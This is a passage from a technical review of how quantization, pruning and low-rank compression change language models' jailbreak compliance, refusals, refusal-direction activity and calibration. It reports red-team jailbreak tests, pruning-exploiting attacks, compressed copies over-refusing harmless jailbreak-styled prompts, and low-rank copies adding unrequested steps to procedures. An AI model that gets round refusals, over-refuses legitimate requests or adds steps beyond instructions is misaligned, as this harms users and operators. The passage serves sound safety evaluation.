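Only two of these changes are statistically significant. The 4-bit Qwen2.5-3B continued into harmful content in 24.2% of cases, compared with 18.0% for the original. The 95% interval for the difference is 2.8 to 9.8 percentage points. The judge labeled the two models' replies differently on 101 requests, and the harmful reply came from the 4-bit model in 68 of them.

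The human labels give a larger estimate of the same shift, 19.4 points, with an interval from 6.0 to 33.4. Kaya labelled all 101 pairs on which the judge had split. Only the copy's reply was harmful in 34 of them and only the original's in 9, which adds about 4.4 points to the estimate. The other 15 points come from just 50 labelled pairs, which represent the 461 on which the judge found no difference. In the larger group of these, each labelled pair represents almost 16 requests, so a single disagreement between the builds moves the estimate by 2.8 points.

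The direction of the shift is much better established than its size. Scoring with Meta's safety classifier Llama Guard also showed an increase, of 11 points. The judge misses harm more often than a person does, partly because of the 128-token limit. Kaya counted a reply as harmful if it had clearly begun to deliver what the request asked for, while the judge usually did so only if the reply contained the harmful content itself, and many replies ended before reaching that content. But Kaya was the only human annotator, and a second person might have used a different threshold.

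Llama-3.2-3B moved the other way: the original complied with 45.0% of the jailbreak prompts and the 4-bit copy with 34.8%. The two differed on 67 prompts, and the original was the one that complied on 54 of them. If the copy were equally likely to differ in either direction, a split that lopsided would occur less than once in a million trials. The 8-bit copy showed no significant change, and tripling the length limit left the 4-bit copy's drop about the same size.

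The copy also refused more harmless prompts, so the change was not purely a gain in safety. WildJailbreak includes 210 legitimate requests written in the style of a jailbreak, and refusals of these rose from 9.5% to 15.2%. On plainly worded safe questions, the copy refused about as often as the original. It seems to have become more sensitive to the jailbreak style without getting better at recognising harm. The evidence on the harmless prompts is weaker, since the comparison was not part of the registered plan and rests on 22 prompts for which the outcome changed.

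Qwen3-4B counts as unaffected, though I would hesitate to call it stable.

The model's 4-bit copy complied with the held-out jailbreak prompts 3.8 percentage points more often than the original, but the difference is not significant after correction for the number of tests. The copy also refused fewer of the harmless prompts written in jailbreak style, 12.4% compared with 21.0% for the original. Both changes suggest that the copy is more permissive.

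### Mirrored, shuffled and random errors

To find out what determined the direction of the two significant shifts, Kaya took the rounding error of each 4-bit build and made other versions of it. If W stands for the original weights and E for the error, the quantized model has the weights W + E. More generally, one can build models with the weights

W + aE

for any number a. At a = 0 this is the original, at a = 1 the 4-bit copy, and at a = −1 a mirror image in which every weight that rounding had raised is lower by the same amount. The block of four weights from the earlier rounding example shows the procedure:

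| Version | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (a = 0) | 0.110 | −0.420 | 0.300 | 0.730 |
| Rounded (a = 1) | 0.117 | −0.420 | 0.270 | 0.730 |
| Mirrored (a = −1) | 0.103 | −0.420 | 0.330 | 0.730 |
| Doubled (a = 2) | 0.124 | −0.420 | 0.240 | 0.730 |
| Shuffled errors | 0.110 | −0.450 | 0.300 | 0.737 |

Shuffling keeps the same errors but assigns them to different weights in the block. Kaya also replaced the errors with Gaussian noise (random numbers drawn from a bell curve) scaled to the same overall size. All these models store their weights at 16 bits and save no memory, so they are useful only for the experiment.

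The table below shows the resulting changes in compliance, in percentage points. The last column gives the loss of likelihood for Llama, which is the drop in log-probability per token on the original model's own harmless replies.

| Build | Qwen2.5-3B, opening supplied | Llama-3.2-3B, model opens | Likelihood loss, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real 4-bit copy | +6.2 | −10.3 | 0.038 |
| W + E at 16 bits | +4.8 | −10.7 | 0.038 |
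| Mirrored | −3.0 | +3.7 | 0.061 |
| Shuffled, three draws | +2.7, −1.8, +0.9 | −7.3, −1.0, −6.0 | 0.066 to 0.069 |
| Gaussian, three draws | +2.0, +1.1, −2.5 | +6.5, +0.3, +0.8 | 0.061 to 0.067 |
| Half the error | +2.7 | −5.8 | 0.005 |
| Twice the error | +10.7 | −17.8 | 0.224 |

The model with weights W + E behaves much like the real 4-bit copy, although it does its arithmetic at 16 bits. The changed weights are therefore enough to produce both shifts. This removes the doubt about software for these two builds, though that doubt remains for Kadadekar's results.

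The six random builds average +0.4 points for Qwen2.5-3B and −1.1 for Llama, neither distinguishable from zero. The mirrored errors point in the opposite direction from the real ones, and the effect changes almost linearly from the mirrored error to the doubled error, by 4.6 points per unit of a for Qwen2.5-3B and −7.2 for Llama. If any disturbance of this size weakened refusal, the mirrored error would have weakened it too. Neither mirrored result is significant by itself, but each differs clearly from the result for the real build.

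Each effect is the sum of a part that reverses when the error is reversed and a part that does not. For Llama, the real and mirrored builds give (−10.3 − 3.7) ÷ 2 = −7.0 points for the reversing part and (−10.3 + 3.7) ÷ 2 = −3.3 points for the rest. So up to a third of Llama's shift may be a general response to damage. The shuffled builds are weak evidence for the same conclusion, since their average shift is nearly half the real one.

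The noise results average close to zero but vary considerably between builds. One shuffled Llama build complied 7.3 points less often than the original, and one Gaussian build 6.5 points more often. The six noise results have a standard deviation of about 5 points, which puts the real build less than two standard deviations from their mean. With so few draws, the real build's shift could still have come by chance from the same distribution as the noise. The experiment supports the narrower claim that the sign of a build's shift depends on its particular errors.

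Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Fragile*, report that simple noise in the weights or activations can substantially weaken safety training. They explain this by a sharp boundary around safe behaviour, which a model can cross after a small change. Their noise does not match the size of a quantizer's error, so their result and this experiment's can both hold. Peng and colleagues (2024) found that random changes leave a model's average safety intact up to a certain distance from its original weights, and 4-bit rounding may stay within that distance in these models.

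### Why a likelihood check can miss the shift

The Llama build with half the error would almost certainly pass a perplexity check. Its loss of 0.005 nats per token (a nat is the unit of the natural logarithm) means it gives each token a probability about 0.5% lower than the original does. But its compliance rate on jailbreak prompts is already 5.8 percentage points lower.

This happens because likelihood and compliance respond differently to small errors. The original model is close to the best possible predictor of its own replies, so their likelihood peaks near the original weights. It falls whether one adds or subtracts the rounding error, but a small error lowers it by almost nothing. The compliance rate has no such peak at the original weights, so even a small error can change it noticeably. Going from half the rounding error to the full error multiplies Llama's likelihood loss by more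 than seven but less than doubles the change in compliance.

No quantizer produces that half-size error, and the corresponding Qwen2.5-3B build showed no significant shift. The real formats point to the same problem, though. MXFP4 lost more likelihood than any other working format in all three models but did not change Qwen2.5-3B's behaviour in the supplied-opening setting. Kaya did not run a task benchmark, so a test with right and wrong answers might have done better.

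### The first tokens and the refusal direction

Errors too small to affect ordinary text can still change whether a model refuses, because a whole reply can depend on which of two almost equally likely openings the model produces. Qi and colleagues found in 2025 that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of a reply. Once a model has begun with an apology it usually goes on to refuse, and once it has begun to comply it tends to continue.

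Llama's shift fits this account. It disappeared when Kaya supplied a generic opening on the same jailbreak prompts, so it seems to arise when the model generates its own opening. Qwen2.5-3B shifted only when given a compliant opening, and the type of request may also have mattered.

Arditi and colleagues showed in 2024 that refusal in many chat models depends on a single direction in the model's internal activity. A model's internal state is a long list of numbers, and the projection onto the refusal direction measures how far that state lies along it. Kadadekar found the direction almost unchanged in quantized models, and Chhabra and Khalili had reported the same in 2025 for 8-bit and AWQ copies. However, the projection can change even when the direction does not.

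Kaya measured that movement at the start of each reply. In the 4-bit Qwen2.5-3B the state moved 0.80 units away from refusal, and in the mirrored build it moved 0.13 units towards it, as their behaviour would suggest. But the state also moved away from refusal by 0.61 units in MXFP4 and 0.66 in one Gaussian build, and neither became significantly more compliant. When the 4-bit copy opened its own replies, the state moved further, by 1.42 units, with no significant change in behaviour.

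In Llama, the state moved only slightly, and the doubled error, which reduced compliance the most, moved it in the wrong direction. Across builds, the correlation between projection and compliance was −0.44 for Qwen2.5-3B, which is not significant, and −0.54 for Llama, which is barely significant. This measurement cannot identify which builds need testing.

One possible reason is that recognising harm and declining to help are separate processes. *Silent Alarm* (Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that the two correspond to different directions in a model's activations, and that a jailbreak can suppress the refusal signal while the harm signal remains. A quantized model could lose either signal, and its reply would look the same in both cases.

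In *The Channel Geometry of Refusal*, Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou offer a more specific explanation for compression of the key-value cache. In their account, whether refusals collapse depends on whether the channels that carry refusal also have extreme values, which a quantizer has trouble representing. Kaya compressed the weights instead, so the explanation may not apply to Kaya's builds.

### Decision margins

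The margin of a decision is the gap between the scores of the two highest-scoring options, such as an opening that refuses and one that complies. *Target-Aware Calibration Data Selection for Preserving Uncertainty in Quantized Language Models* (2026) shows that if quantization changes every score by less than half the margin, the best option stays the best. Scores of 5.0 and 4.0 keep their order if each changes by less than 0.5, but scores of 5.0 and 4.9 can switch order if each changes by 0.06.

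Researchers disagree about how quantization changes margins. In *Which Decisions Low-Bit Quantization Breaks, and How to Predict Them* (2026), a study of sixteen models, Wu, Dhiman and Koshiyama argue that it shrinks them instead of adding random noise. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) describes the proposed shrinkage as roughly linear, so that a margin m becomes about c·m, with c below 1.

Shrinking the margin alone would never reverse a choice, because the margin would still be positive. It would matter when a model samples tokens from its probabilities. With two options and a margin of 3, the runner-up has a 4.7% chance of being picked, and if the margin shrinks to 2.4, the chance rises to 8.3%. A smaller margin also makes it easier for any other error to reverse the choice.

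The results of two experiments that didn't test refusal are more consistent with random noise. *The Vulnerability Window* (2026) examines quantized reward models, which score the replies of other models, and treats the change in margin as random with an average of zero. Between 89% and 100% of reversals occurred where the original margin was less than twice the typical size of the noise. *Quantizing Diffusion LLMs under Parallel Decoding* (2026) covers models that fill in several tokens at once. Among choices with very small margins, quantization reversed 47% in one model and 51% in the other, close to the 50% expected by chance.

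*QuantiBias* (2026) uses such noise to explain why a model can keep its refusals while its open-ended answers become more biased. If σ is the typical size of the noise, a decision with margin m reverses with probability Φ(−m/σ), where Φ is the cumulative bell curve. This probability is 31% when the margin is half of σ and about 0.003% when it is four times σ. The noise doubles in size with each bit removed. Behaviour with wide margins looks unaffected until the noise approaches the size of those margins, and refusals of openly harmful requests may often have wide margins.

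This also suggests why the choice of prompts matters so much. If a model refuses nearly everything in a test, noise can only produce compliance. On jailbreak prompts that it answers about half the time, some near ties lean toward refusal and others toward compliance, so the effects of independent noise would mostly cancel. That describes the 8-bit churn well but not the 4-bit Llama, where the reversals went 54 to 13. This imbalance may arise because a build applies the same weight errors to every prompt. Those errors can push similar prompts in the same direction, while another build's errors push them the other way.

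Xu and colleagues similarly argue that if refusal depends on a single layer, the margins of many prompts are close together, so as the cache error grows, they cross the refusal threshold at nearly the same point.

### Why audits of the same model disagree

Kaya repeated the tests with other real 4-bit formats, each in the setting where the default build had shifted.

| Format | Qwen2.5-3B, opening supplied | Llama-3.2-3B, model opens |
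|---|---|---|
| mlx-lm default | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| AWQ | +4.8 | +1.0 |
| GPTQ | build failed | −5.2 |
| MXFP4 | −0.7 | −16.0 |
| Q4_K_M | −1.2 | +2.5 |

AWQ reproduced the shift in only one of the two models. MXFP4's errors are almost unrelated to those of the default format (a cosine similarity of 0.07 for Llama), yet MXFP4 moved Llama further in the same direction. Similar behaviour evidently doesn't require similar errors, which is another reason to suspect that damage makes Llama somewhat more likely to refuse.

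On ordinary text, knowing which passages one quantization method handles badly allows a fair guess about which ones another will. Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Some Inputs Break Low-Bit LLM Quantization?*, compared 50 pairs of methods at 3 and 4 bits and found an average correlation of 0.82 between their errors on the same texts. Kaya's results don't allow a similar prediction for refusals.

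In Kadadekar's audit, Llama-3.2-3B's refusal rate fell by more than 20 points under both AWQ and GPTQ. In Kaya's tests, the AWQ copy showed no shift and the GPTQ copy complied less. The two studies used different prompts and different software to make the files, so the method's name is evidently a poor guide to how a particular build behaves. Q4_K_M changed the refusal rate very little in both studies, although it still changed the labels of 11.5% to 15.8% of Kaya's prompts.

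None of this rules out a modest average loss across models. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* reports that refusals fell by 3.6 points at 4 bits in pooled results from several small models, after the keyword detector was corrected against human labels. Kaya's three models are too few to test for an average loss of that size, and they cannot show what would happen in much larger models.

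Kaya advises using 8 bits where memory allows, since no 8-bit build showed a significant shift after correction. An 8-bit build takes almost twice the memory of the default 4-bit build. Someone whose machine can hold only the 4-bit build has to test that particular build against the original model.

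## Pruned and low-rank models

Pruning sets some weights to zero, and low-rank truncation replaces whole weight matrices with approximations. Both can change a model much more than quantization, which rounds each weight to a nearby value. The size of the change depends on how much the engineer removes, and light and heavy removal seem to affect safety differently.

### How the two methods choose what to remove

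Magnitude pruning removes the weights closest to zero, and low-rank truncation keeps only the strongest patterns in a table of weights. Here are both, applied to a layer with two inputs and two outputs:

| Version | Weights for output 1 | Weights for output 2 | Errors (original minus copy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3, 1 | 1, 3 | none |
| Magnitude pruning, half removed | 3, 0 | 0, 3 | 0, 1 and 1, 0 |
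| Low-rank truncation, one pattern kept | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 1, −1 and −1, 1 |

Magnitude is a poor guide when some inputs are much larger than others. Wanda therefore also takes the inputs into account, using a score that Hasan, Rugina and Wang (2024), in *Pruning for Protection*, write as

S_ij = |W_ij| · ‖X_j‖

where W_ij is the weight from input j to output i, and ‖X_j‖ is the square root of the summed squares of input j over the calibration data. Wanda compares the weights that feed the same output and removes the lowest-scoring share. If the two inputs above have norms of 1 and 5, the weights for output 1 score 3 × 1 = 3 and 1 × 5 = 5, so Wanda removes the 3 and keeps the 1. SparseGPT also adjusts the remaining weights to make up for the missing ones.

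Von Rad and colleagues zeroed half the weights of Llama-3.1-8B in two ways. Unstructured pruning, which scatters the zeros throughout the model, raised throughput by 2%. The 2:4 pattern, which zeros two weights in every group of four, raised it by 72%. Neither reduced the model's memory use in their tests. Structured pruning removes whole neurons or layers, which makes the model itself smaller.

Low-rank truncation uses the singular value decomposition (SVD), which writes a table as a sum of patterns, each the product of one column and one row. The table above is the sum of a pattern with 2 in every cell and a weaker one with the entries 1, −1, −1 and 1. Dropping the weaker pattern leaves the twos, which the copy can store as the column (1, 1) and the row (2, 2), though this saves no space on a table this small. Both outputs are still exact when the two inputs are equal. When the inputs differ,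 the outputs are wrong by the same amount in opposite directions.

### Removing half the weights

In *Decoding Compressed Trust*, Hong, Duan and colleagues (2024) halved the size of three models with 13 billion weights (Llama 2, its chat version, and Vicuna), either by rounding the weights to 8 bits or by 2:4 pruning. They scored the compressed models from 0 to 100 on eight aspects of trustworthiness, including toxicity, privacy and fairness. Rounding lowered scores by less than 3 points on every aspect, but pruning lowered them by more than 5 points on at least three.

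They then compressed Llama 2 Chat further. At 4 bits it lost no more than 5 points on any of the eight aspects, and with GPTQ its ethics score rose from 54.1 to 76.3. At 3 bits the GPTQ version lost about 50 points on toxicity but only about 8 on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. Kadadekar and Kaya have since found larger shifts in refusals at 4 bits, though in smaller models and on different tests.

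Refusals made some of these scores harder to interpret. In a fairness test based on predicting people's income, the 8-bit copy refused more than half the time. The benchmark counted each refusal as a negative prediction, so the copy looked fair to men and women even though it was useless as a predictor.

The later comparison by von Rad and colleagues covers seven techniques and more than 40 datasets. Their safety score averages the results for jailbreaks, plainly harmful requests and harmless questions that sound dangerous. Each result is expressed as a percentage of the original model's, so a score of 100 means no change on average.

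| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Wanda, 50% | 100.7 | 76.7 |
| Wanda, 2:4 | 95.7 | 89.3 |
| SparseGPT, 50% | 100.9 | 78.3 |
| SparseGPT, 2:4 | 99.1 | 92.3 |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 98.0 | 93.1 |
| GPTQ, 4-bit | 84.4 | 86.8 |
| SmoothQuant, 8-bit | 101.9 | 96.3 |
| Minitron, layers removed, then distilled | 86.4 | not tested |
| Minitron, layers narrowed, then distilled | 84.2 | not tested |
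| Low-Rank Clone, distilled | not tested | 71.9 |

Across these 17 copies, the rank correlation between retained performance and retained safety was −0.04, so benchmark scores would not have identified the safer ones. Fairness and privacy also had no significant correlation with performance, while truthfulness, robustness and ethics correlated strongly with it (0.73 to 0.90). With 17 copies, a correlation must reach about 0.48 to be significant, so a moderate link between performance and safety could still exist.

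The averages hide large changes in their component scores. Llama-3.1-8B scores 95.7 after 2:4 pruning with Wanda, but its refusal rate on plainly harmful requests fell from 87.0% to 59.5%. Higher scores on the other two components offset most of that drop. The score on harmless questions, one of the two, rose from 57.0 to 65.0, which suggests that the pruned model became more permissive overall.

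The other gain, in jailbreak resistance, is doubtful because the judge agreed with a human on only 8 of 13 jailbreak replies, and some of the published figures look like copying errors. For example, 90.97 appears both as the jailbreak score of three pruned Llama copies and as the original Qwen's refusal rate for plainly harmful requests.

### Light pruning and jailbreaks

In several experiments, removing a small share of the weights made models harder to jailbreak. Hasan and colleagues put each of 225 harmful tasks into ten jailbreak prompts and sent all 2,250 combinations to three models with 7 billion weights each. They used Wanda to prune only the attention layers, which relate tokens to one another. These layers hold about a third of the weights in Llama 2 7B, so removing 20% of their weights removes about 6% of the model.

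With light pruning, Llama 2 Chat refused more often, by 8.5% on average across five categories of harm. At 30% pruning, it did worse than the original model. Light pruning also improved Vicuna but not Mistral, which was the least resistant of the three before pruning.

Their other tests add little support. When they put harmful requests from AdvBench into the same jailbreak prompts, Llama 2 Chat refused 5,699 of 5,720 before pruning and 5,706 after 20% pruning. They also ran GCG, an automated attack that searches for a string of tokens to append to a request. It succeeded on 4 of 10 requests against the original model and on none against the copy with 30% pruning. They call this difference significant (p = 0.03), but Fisher's exact test, a standard choice for such small counts, gives a two-sided p of about 0.09.

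*Compressed but Compromised?*, a NeurIPS 2025 workshop paper, reports the same pattern more broadly. Pruning 10–30% of the weights and quantizing down to 4 bits both increased resistance to jailbreaks, but heavier compression reduced it. The quantization result agrees with Kaya's result for 4-bit Llama-3.2-3B, which complied with fewer jailbreaks than the original model, but not with Kadadekar's results for AWQ and GPTQ builds.

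Pruning did not benefit Qwen2.5-7B, a newer model. *Fewer Weights, More Problems* (2025), a paper on attacks that exploit pruning, includes results for untampered copies of the model. All figures are percentages, and the last column averages five benchmarks.

| Pruning | Jailbreak success | Over-refusal | GSM8K | Average ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.7 | 0.4 | 80.1 | 71.2 |
| Magnitude, 20% | 8.0 | 0.3 | 78.9 | 68.2 |
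| Wanda, 20% | 9.3 | 0.8 | 79.6 | 70.4 |
| SparseGPT, 20% | 9.0 | 0.9 | 77.0 | 69.5 |
| SparseGPT, 50% | 17.3 | 1.1 | 68.5 | 58.1 |
| SparseGPT, 2:4 | 25.0 | 2.8 | 39.5 | 42.1 |
| Magnitude, 50% | 5.7 | 1.2 | 0.0 | 24.6 |

None of the three copies with 20% removed resisted jailbreaks better than the original. With SparseGPT, heavier pruning made the attacks more successful, and the 2:4 copy was the most vulnerable. Von Rad and colleagues found the opposite order for the same model and method, with much lower jailbreak resistance at 50% than at 2:4, which is another reason to distrust their jailbreak figures.

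The calibration data used for pruning also affects safety. In *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), requests with an adversarial suffix succeeded 9% of the time against the original Llama 2. Pruning with Wanda raised the rate to 13% when the calibration data was alignment data and 24% when it was Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. Magnitude pruning, which uses no calibration data, raised it to 35%. Pruning, unlike quantization, also tended to change where in the network the refusal direction came from.

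### Better judgment, lower ability or over-refusal

The copy in the table that best resists jailbreaks, at 5.7%, was magnitude-pruned and solved none of the GSM8K problems. Its resistance almost certainly results from the ability it lost to pruning.

That explanation fits light pruning less well. At 20% pruning, Llama 2 Chat's scores fell only from 48.3 to 47.5 on MMLU and from 19.7 to 18.2 on GSM8K. Hasan and colleagues also counted a failed attempt at a harmful task as a successful jailbreak, so clumsy answers cannot explain the gain in jailbreak resistance. They conclude that pruning did not reduce the model's understanding.

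Their evidence for this is mostly multiple-choice, though, and *The Benchmark Illusion* (2026) reports that pruned models can pick an answer from a list even when they no longer produce it unaided. The correct first token often drops from first to third or fourth in the model's ranking. A small loss of ability could also increase refusals directly. A jailbreak that sets up a story or role works only if the model follows it, and a model that loses track may refuse the underlying request as usual.

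Hasan and colleagues argue instead that pruning helps safety training generalise to unfamiliar prompts, because the pruned models they measured had sharper attention and assigned lower probability to the artificial wording of jailbreaks. But a model that reacts to the wording might equally refuse a harmless request in the same wording, and Kaya's 4-bit Llama did refuse more of those.

A test that could separate the three explanations would put harmful and harmless tasks into the same jailbreak prompts:

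| If the cause is | Harmful task in a jailbreak | Harmless task in the same jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Better judgment | More refusals | As many good answers as before |
| Over-refusal | More refusals | More refusals |
| Lower ability | More refusals or failed attempts | More failed attempts, or answers that ignore the role |

The two refusal rates can be combined into d′, a measure from signal detection theory:

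d′ = z(refusal rate on harmful prompts) − z(refusal rate on harmless prompts)

where z converts a rate into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 97% becomes 1.88. A model that merely becomes more cautious refuses more of both kinds of prompt and keeps roughly the same d′. Better judgment raises d′.

*What Breaks and What Comes Back* (2026) examines small models that had whole layers removed. Pruning cut their refusal rate on unsafe prompts from 66–97%, depending on the model family, to 29–51%. The original Qwen refused 97% of unsafe prompts and 51% of harmless ones. A copy that was pruned and then retrained without any safety examples refused 50% of unsafe prompts and 6% of harmless ones.

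The copy is much more permissive, which makes it far worse on unsafe prompts and far better on harmless ones. It is also somewhat worse at telling the two kinds of prompts apart. Its d′ fell from 1.86 to 1.55, although the gap between the refusal rates hardly changed, from 46 to 44 points. These rates come from a program that looks for refusal phrases, which agreed with human labels on 92% of 240 replies.

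Another way to detect lost ability is to disable refusal and see whether the pruned model still produces less harmful text than the original. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) applied this test to models after removing weights involved in harmful output. With refusal disabled, Llama's instruction-tuned model and two versions of OLMo still produced less harm, so refusals did not fully explain the reduction. In Mistral's instruction-tuned model, the reduction disappeared. This pruning targeted harmful output, but the same test would work on a copy lightly pruned to save money.

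Llama 2 Chat lost little benchmark performance at 20% pruning, so general incompetence is unlikely to explain its safety gain, but over-refusal could still plausibly explain it instead of better judgment. Qwen2.5-7B showed no gain. Light pruning is therefore a poor candidate for a general safety measure, and it barely reduces inference costs unless the weights are removed in a pattern that chips can exploit.

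### Low-rank models that add steps to a procedure

*Decomposed Trust* (2025) examines privacy, adversarial robustness, ethics and fairness in low-rank models. *Fidelity Is Not Safety* (Kennedy and Kennedy, 2026) tests whether a compressed model can follow a written procedure without adding to it, which is closer to everyday work.

Each prompt contained two invented operating procedures, a target and a distractor. Each procedure had ten ordered steps and an eleventh that depended on whether the system was in maintenance mode. The model had to list the target's exact steps. Kennedy and Kennedy counted the steps in its answer that belonged to other procedures in their collection and compared the count with the original model's on the same prompts. For Mistral and Llama, they used 24 procedures, two wordings and three random seeds, which gave 144 comparisons per copy.

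They treat a copy as acceptable on perplexity if the figure is at most 1.15 times the original's.

| Model | Compression | Perplexity ratio | Extra steps per answer (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Low-rank, light | 1.07 | +1.73 (1.08 to 2.42) |
| Mistral-7B | Low-rank, heavier | 1.20 | +2.93 (2.15 to 3.75) |
| Mistral-7B | Magnitude pruning | 1.18 | −0.15 (−0.38 to 0.04) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Low-rank, light | 1.09 | +0.06 (0.00 to 0.17) |
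| Llama-3.1-8B | Low-rank, heavier | 1.29 | +1.29 (0.74 to 1.88) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Magnitude pruning | 1.29 | +0.07 (0.02 to 0.13) |
| Qwen3-8B | Low-rank | 1.17 | +0.21 (0.04 to 0.38) |
| Qwen3-8B | Magnitude pruning | 1.17 | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.00) |

In all three models, low-rank copies added steps, while magnitude-pruned copies with similar perplexity added almost none. The evidence that the low-rank copies pass the usual checks is weaker. Kennedy and Kennedy count the Qwen copy as an example, but its perplexity ratio of 1.17 exceeds their own limit. The Llama copy that failed was far above that limit. Only the Mistral copy passed the perplexity check and then clearly failed.

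The word "invent" in their account may also mislead, because the count covers steps from any other procedure in the collection, including the distractor in the prompt. A model that mixed up the two texts it was given would therefore score badly without making anything up. The models also only listed steps and did not carry them out. Mixing up procedures and inventing steps pose similar risks for an operator, since an agent that takes a step from the wrong procedure can do damage, but the remedy for mix-ups might be as simple as keeping other procedures out of the prompt.

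Kennedy and Kennedy attribute the failure to the structure of the error. They measure the share of the squared error that falls on its eight strongest patterns and the size of the total error relative to the weights. In the two-by-two example, the single strongest pattern holds all of the truncation error but only half of the pruning error. The contrast is much smaller in the real models, where the eight strongest patterns hold 0.80% of the squared error for the light Mistral truncation and 0.54% for the pruned copy. The pruned copy's total error was twice as large, so size alone does not explain the result, but such a small difference in structure is weak evidence for a mechanism. Heavy enough quantization also produced a small excess of extra steps, 0.10 per answer.

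They used the two numbers to build a screen that needs no test prompts. It flags a copy if the first number exceeds 0.7% and the second exceeds 1%. The screen sorted all six Mistral and Llama copies correctly, but they had fitted its limits to those same six copies. They also ran it on a wider range of low-rank and pruned copies of both models, but have not yet tested whether the copies it flags there add steps.

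## Confidence and calibration after compression

A model that is sometimes wrong is still useful if its confidence shows which answers to check. After compression, the model may be less accurate but no less confident, or its confidence may no longer separate right answers from wrong ones.

### Two measures of confidence

The formula for the expected calibration error, the weighted average gap between confidence and accuracy, is

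ECE = Σ (n_m / N) · |acc(m) − conf(m)|

where group m holds n_m of the N answers, with accuracy acc(m) and average confidence conf(m). If a model gives 100 answers at 90% confidence and 75 of them are right, the error is |0.75 − 0.90| = 0.15, or 15 percentage points.

*Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) points out that the calibration error depends on how many groups the researcher chooses. A model can also have zero error even when its confidence doesn't help anyone find the wrong answers. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) gives the example of a model that attaches the same confidence to every answer, equal to its overall accuracy. Researchers therefore also report the AUROC, the chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better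 than chance, and 1 is perfect.

Neither measure replaces a safety test, since Kadadekar found that calibration drift did not identify the builds that had lost refusals.

### Confidence in quantized models

Khan, L and Misri (2026), in *Bits or permutations?*, simulated plain rounding in two very small models and gave each 1,200 multiple-choice questions.

| Model | Bits | Accuracy | Average confidence | Calibration error | AUROC |
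|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 16 | 49.4% | 67.6% | 0.182 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 6 | 51.2% | 67.9% | 0.167 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 4 | 35.1% | 68.3% | 0.332 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 16 | 67.4% | 91.4% | 0.240 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 6 | 68.3% | 92.6% | 0.242 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 4 | 61.8% | 90.2% | 0.284 | 0.75 |

Quantizing to 4 bits lowered both models' accuracy but not their confidence. The smaller model's confidence was also barely better than chance at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. However, this was the crudest quantizer, applied to models far smaller than most people use, and an accuracy test would have caught the 14-point drop. At 6 bits, calibration was about as good as in the original models.

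Other studies found that quantization lowered confidence. *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (2025) reports mostly small changes. Confidence was slightly lower in most 4-bit copies, with a few larger drops, such as 13% for Llama-2-7B on a toxicity dataset. *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models* (Cacioli, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Proskurina and colleagues in which 4-bit GPTQ lowered confidence in the true answer and raised calibration error. The effect was largest on questions where the original model was already unsure.

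Cacioli compared Llama-3-8B at about 5 bits and at 16 bits on 3,000 trivia questions. Across four subjects, the AUROC ranged from 0.62 to 0.71 at 5 bits and from 0.64 to 0.68 at 16 bits, and the subjects ranked in the same order. On a second measure, which adjusts for the model's accuracy in each subject, arts ranked worst at 5 bits and best at 16. Cacioli had chosen a subject for extra training from the 5-bit scores but had to evaluate the result at 16 bits, where the diagnosis no longer held. The adjusted measure is unstable at scores as low as some of these, so the AUROC is better evidence, and it suggests that rounding to 5 bits did little harm.

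### Answers that change while accuracy stays the same

A compressed model can answer many questions differently from the original and still have nearly the same accuracy. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) compared compressed models with their originals question by question and counted "flips", answers that went from right to wrong or from wrong to right. In one comparison of six quantization schemes on seven tasks, accuracy changed by at most 2%, while up to 13.6% of answers flipped.

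Suppose a model answers 500 of 1,000 four-option questions correctly. Compression changes 10% of the right answers, so 50 become wrong. It also changes 20% of the wrong answers, or 100, and half of these become right. Accuracy is still 50%, but 100 answers have switched between right and wrong, so the flip rate is 10%. Another 50 answers moved from one wrong option to another, which Dutta and colleagues don't count as flips.

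Compression turns right answers wrong about as often as it turns wrong answers right, because models assign less confidence to their wrong answers. For the chat version of Llama-2-70B on MMLU, the average probability margin was 0.76 when the answer was right and 0.43 when it was wrong. In a 4-bit AWQ copy, 3.8% of the right answers and 9.5% of the wrong ones changed. When a wrong answer changes, the new answer is also right somewhat more than a third of the time, since the remaining options are not equally likely.

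The flips are concentrated where the model was already unsure, which is mostly reassuring for someone who acts only on confident answers. It is less reassuring for a company that has learned from its records which questions a model handles well, because some of that knowledge no longer applies to the copy. Dutta and colleagues treat flips only as a warning that behaviour has changed, but they also found lower quality in open-ended conversation. GPT-4, acting as judge, scored the same 70B model at 7.43 out of 10 and its 4-bit GPTQ copy at 6.80.

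### Conformal prediction

Calibration error describes how far to trust one answer. Conformal prediction instead gives the user a set of possible answers, built so that the right one is in the set at a chosen rate, for instance 90%. It works in three steps:

1. Set aside some questions with known answers, say 1,000, and record the probability that the model gave to the right option on each.
2. Find the cutoff that about 90% of those probabilities reach. Suppose it is 0.12.
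3. For each new question, return every option with a probability of at least 0.12.

If the model assigns six options probabilities of 0.70, 0.15, 0.08, 0.04, 0.02 and 0.01, the set contains two of them. If it assigns 0.30, 0.25, 0.20, 0.15, 0.06 and 0.04, the set contains four. A larger set indicates more uncertainty. A second version adds options from most to least probable until their total probability passes a cutoff, which generally gives larger sets.

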